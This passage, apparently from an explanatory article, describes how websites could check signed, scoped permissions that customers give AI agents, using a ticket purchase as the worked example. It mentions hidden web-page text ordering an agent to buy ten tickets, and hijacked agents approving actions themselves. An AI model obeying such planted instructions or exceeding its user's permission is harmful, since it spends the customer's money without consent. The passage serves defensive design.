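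An exemption for assistive software would only partly help. To claim it, she would have to tell every site that she has a disability. The makers of other agents could claim it too, so sites would then require proof, which would bring back the list of approved software.

### Checking the permission and limiting the action

A site can avoid some of these problems by checking what the customer has allowed instead of which software she uses. Loosemore recommends three checks on every consequential request from a declared agent: who sent it, whether the customer's permission covers this exact action, and whether the action stays within the site's own limits. The checks protect against agents that an attacker has hijacked, since a well-behaved agent would keep to its permission anyway.

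Loosemore expects that the systems people already use to log in, and to give apps limited access to their accounts, will remain the foundation. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues similarly proposed extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "log in with" buttons, with credentials for the agent and a record of what the user has delegated to it.

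The first check ("No signature, no entry" in Loosemore's diagram) could bring back the approved list if a site accepted only the signatures of well-known companies. But a site could also let a customer who already has an account register her own agent's public key, as she might register a second phone. The site would then be relying on its own customer, and no manufacturer, issuer or Anchor would need to approve the agent.

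Suppose the fan does this with the ticket seller. The night before the sale, she approves the following permission on her phone. She uses her fingerprint or PIN to unlock a passkey, a type of login key standardised by the industry group FIDO Alliance, and the phone signs the permission with it.

| Part of the permission | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Agent | The public key of her own agent |
| Seller | tickets.example |
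| Action | Buy up to two tickets for one named concert |
| Price | At most $180 in total, including fees |
| Time | 1 December, 10:00 to 10:30 |
| Uses | One |

When the sale opens, the purchase goes as follows.

1. The agent chooses two seats at $82 each and sends the order with the permission.
2. The seller replies with a fresh random number, which the agent signs with its own key. Someone who had merely copied the permission could not do this.
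3. The seller checks the fan's signature, compares the order with each line of the permission, and makes sure she has not cancelled it.
4. The seller applies its own cap of four tickets per account, charges $164, and marks the permission as used.
5. It sends a receipt to the fan's phone, with a button to cancel within a set time.

Other orders under the same permission would turn out differently.

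| What the agent sends instead | Result |
|---|---|
| Two tickets for $196, after a price rise | The seller holds the seats and asks the fan to approve the new price |
| Ten tickets for $820, on the orders of hidden text in a web page | Refused, because both the number and the price are too high |
| Two tickets for $164 at 10:45 | Refused, because the permission has expired |
| A second pair for $164 at 10:05, after the first purchase | Refused, because the permission allows one use |

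The seller applies the same test to a commercial cloud agent and the hobbyist's program, and either can fail it. The seller never asks what browser, operating system or AI model the agent uses.

A cap at one seller doesn't limit what the agent spends elsewhere. If the fan signs similar permissions for three sellers, hoping one will have seats, a faulty agent could spend $540. She can prevent this by giving it a card number with a total limit of $180, so the bank declines a second purchase. Loosemore thinks early payment schemes show how a signed instruction, a restricted payment method and a proper record might fit together.

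### When no permission comes with the order

Many agents will not present a signed permission, including local ones that look to the site like their users. The seller can rely only on Loosemore's limits on the action for these agents, since those limits apply no matter who seems to be performing it.

The seller could, for instance, require approval on the customer's phone for any order above $200. The four-ticket cap would stop a hijacked agent from buying ten tickets. If it tried to buy four, for $328, the fan would get a prompt and could refuse. If it bought two for $164, the purchase would go through, and she would have to rely on the receipt and the cancel button.

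These limits apply to people as well as agents. A lower threshold catches more mistakes but interrupts more customers, who may get used to approving without reading. The agent must also be unable to give the approval itself. An assistant that can operate other apps on the phone could press an ordinary "yes" button, which is a reason to require a fingerprint or PIN at that point too.

Some actions are harder to make reversible than others. Free cancellation protects the fan from her agent's mistakes, but a scalper with 500 accounts could use it to hold 2,000 seats while looking for buyers, then return the unsold ones. The seller could let each customer cancel once for free and charge after that. A refund can't undo an agent's mistake in sending someone's medical history to the wrong company, so a site handling such data would need the confirmation before the data is sent.

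### Where permission does not help

Signed permissions do not stop a scalper with 500 accounts, because he can sign one for each account. The seller still needs a purchase limit tied to something that is hard to get in large numbers.

The method does not cover bulk reading of public pages. A crawler that copies an encyclopedia has no customer account and makes no purchase that the site could confirm or reverse. Each page view is harmless on its own, so the site needs a rate limit instead.

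Legitimate requests can also be a burden. Loosemore mentions a Dutch municipality where objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them. The objectors may all have wanted to object, and signed permission from each of them would not have reduced the number of cases officials had to read. Loosemore is unsure whether an approach that works for payments will carry over to benefits, health, housing and complaints. A spending cap can limit a ticket order, but an equivalent limit is hard to write for a benefits application.

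Somebody also has to translate the request into limits. "Two tickets for $180" is easy to check, but "decent seats, not too expensive" is too vague to check directly. If the agent does the translating, a hijacked agent can write a permission that allows more than the fan intended. Her protection then depends on reading the permission before she signs it.

Small developers could also lose out. Srinivasan supports stronger identification but warns of a new cartel if only agents approved by a few identity providers can use the web. She suggests simpler registration and exemptions for open-source and hobbyist developers, and wants competition authorities to watch how platforms use the new checks. Developers can avoid the identity providers by registering a key directly with each site, but only at sites that offer that option, and a shop that would rather not serve outside agents has little reason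 to offer it.

### What a permission reveals

A site can learn more from a signed permission than from a visit. The fan's permission shows the seller that she would pay $180 for tickets priced at $164, so a seller that sets prices customer by customer could charge her $16 more. She could leave the price out of the permission and set the limit at her bank instead. The seller would then learn only whether the payment succeeded, though the bank would know the most she was willing to spend.

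Flanagan worries that records of delegated authority could show what people were trying to do and which decisions they were willing to hand over. The risk grows when an agent passes part of a job to a second agent, since each service along the way may receive a copy of the original instructions. She points out that a service can confirm an agent's authority without learning who gave it. A clinic's public booking page, for example, might need proof only that the agent may reserve one appointment, with no record that the person it acts for is also looking for work.

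Srinivasan describes digital wallets that would let an agent build up a reputation, such as 10,000 transactions without a violation. A small agent could earn trust this way without a well-known company behind it, but sites could use the wallet to link its user's visits, as they could with Alice's web address. Registering a different key with each seller would prevent this, but the agent couldn't then carry its reputation from one seller to another.

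Receipts create a similar conflict. If the fan says she never approved the order, the seller needs the permission, the agent's signature and the time of purchase to respond to her claim. These records also show what she wanted, what she could afford and which software she trusted with her money. The seller could keep them all until the refund and dispute period ends, then delete the permission and keep only a record of the sale.
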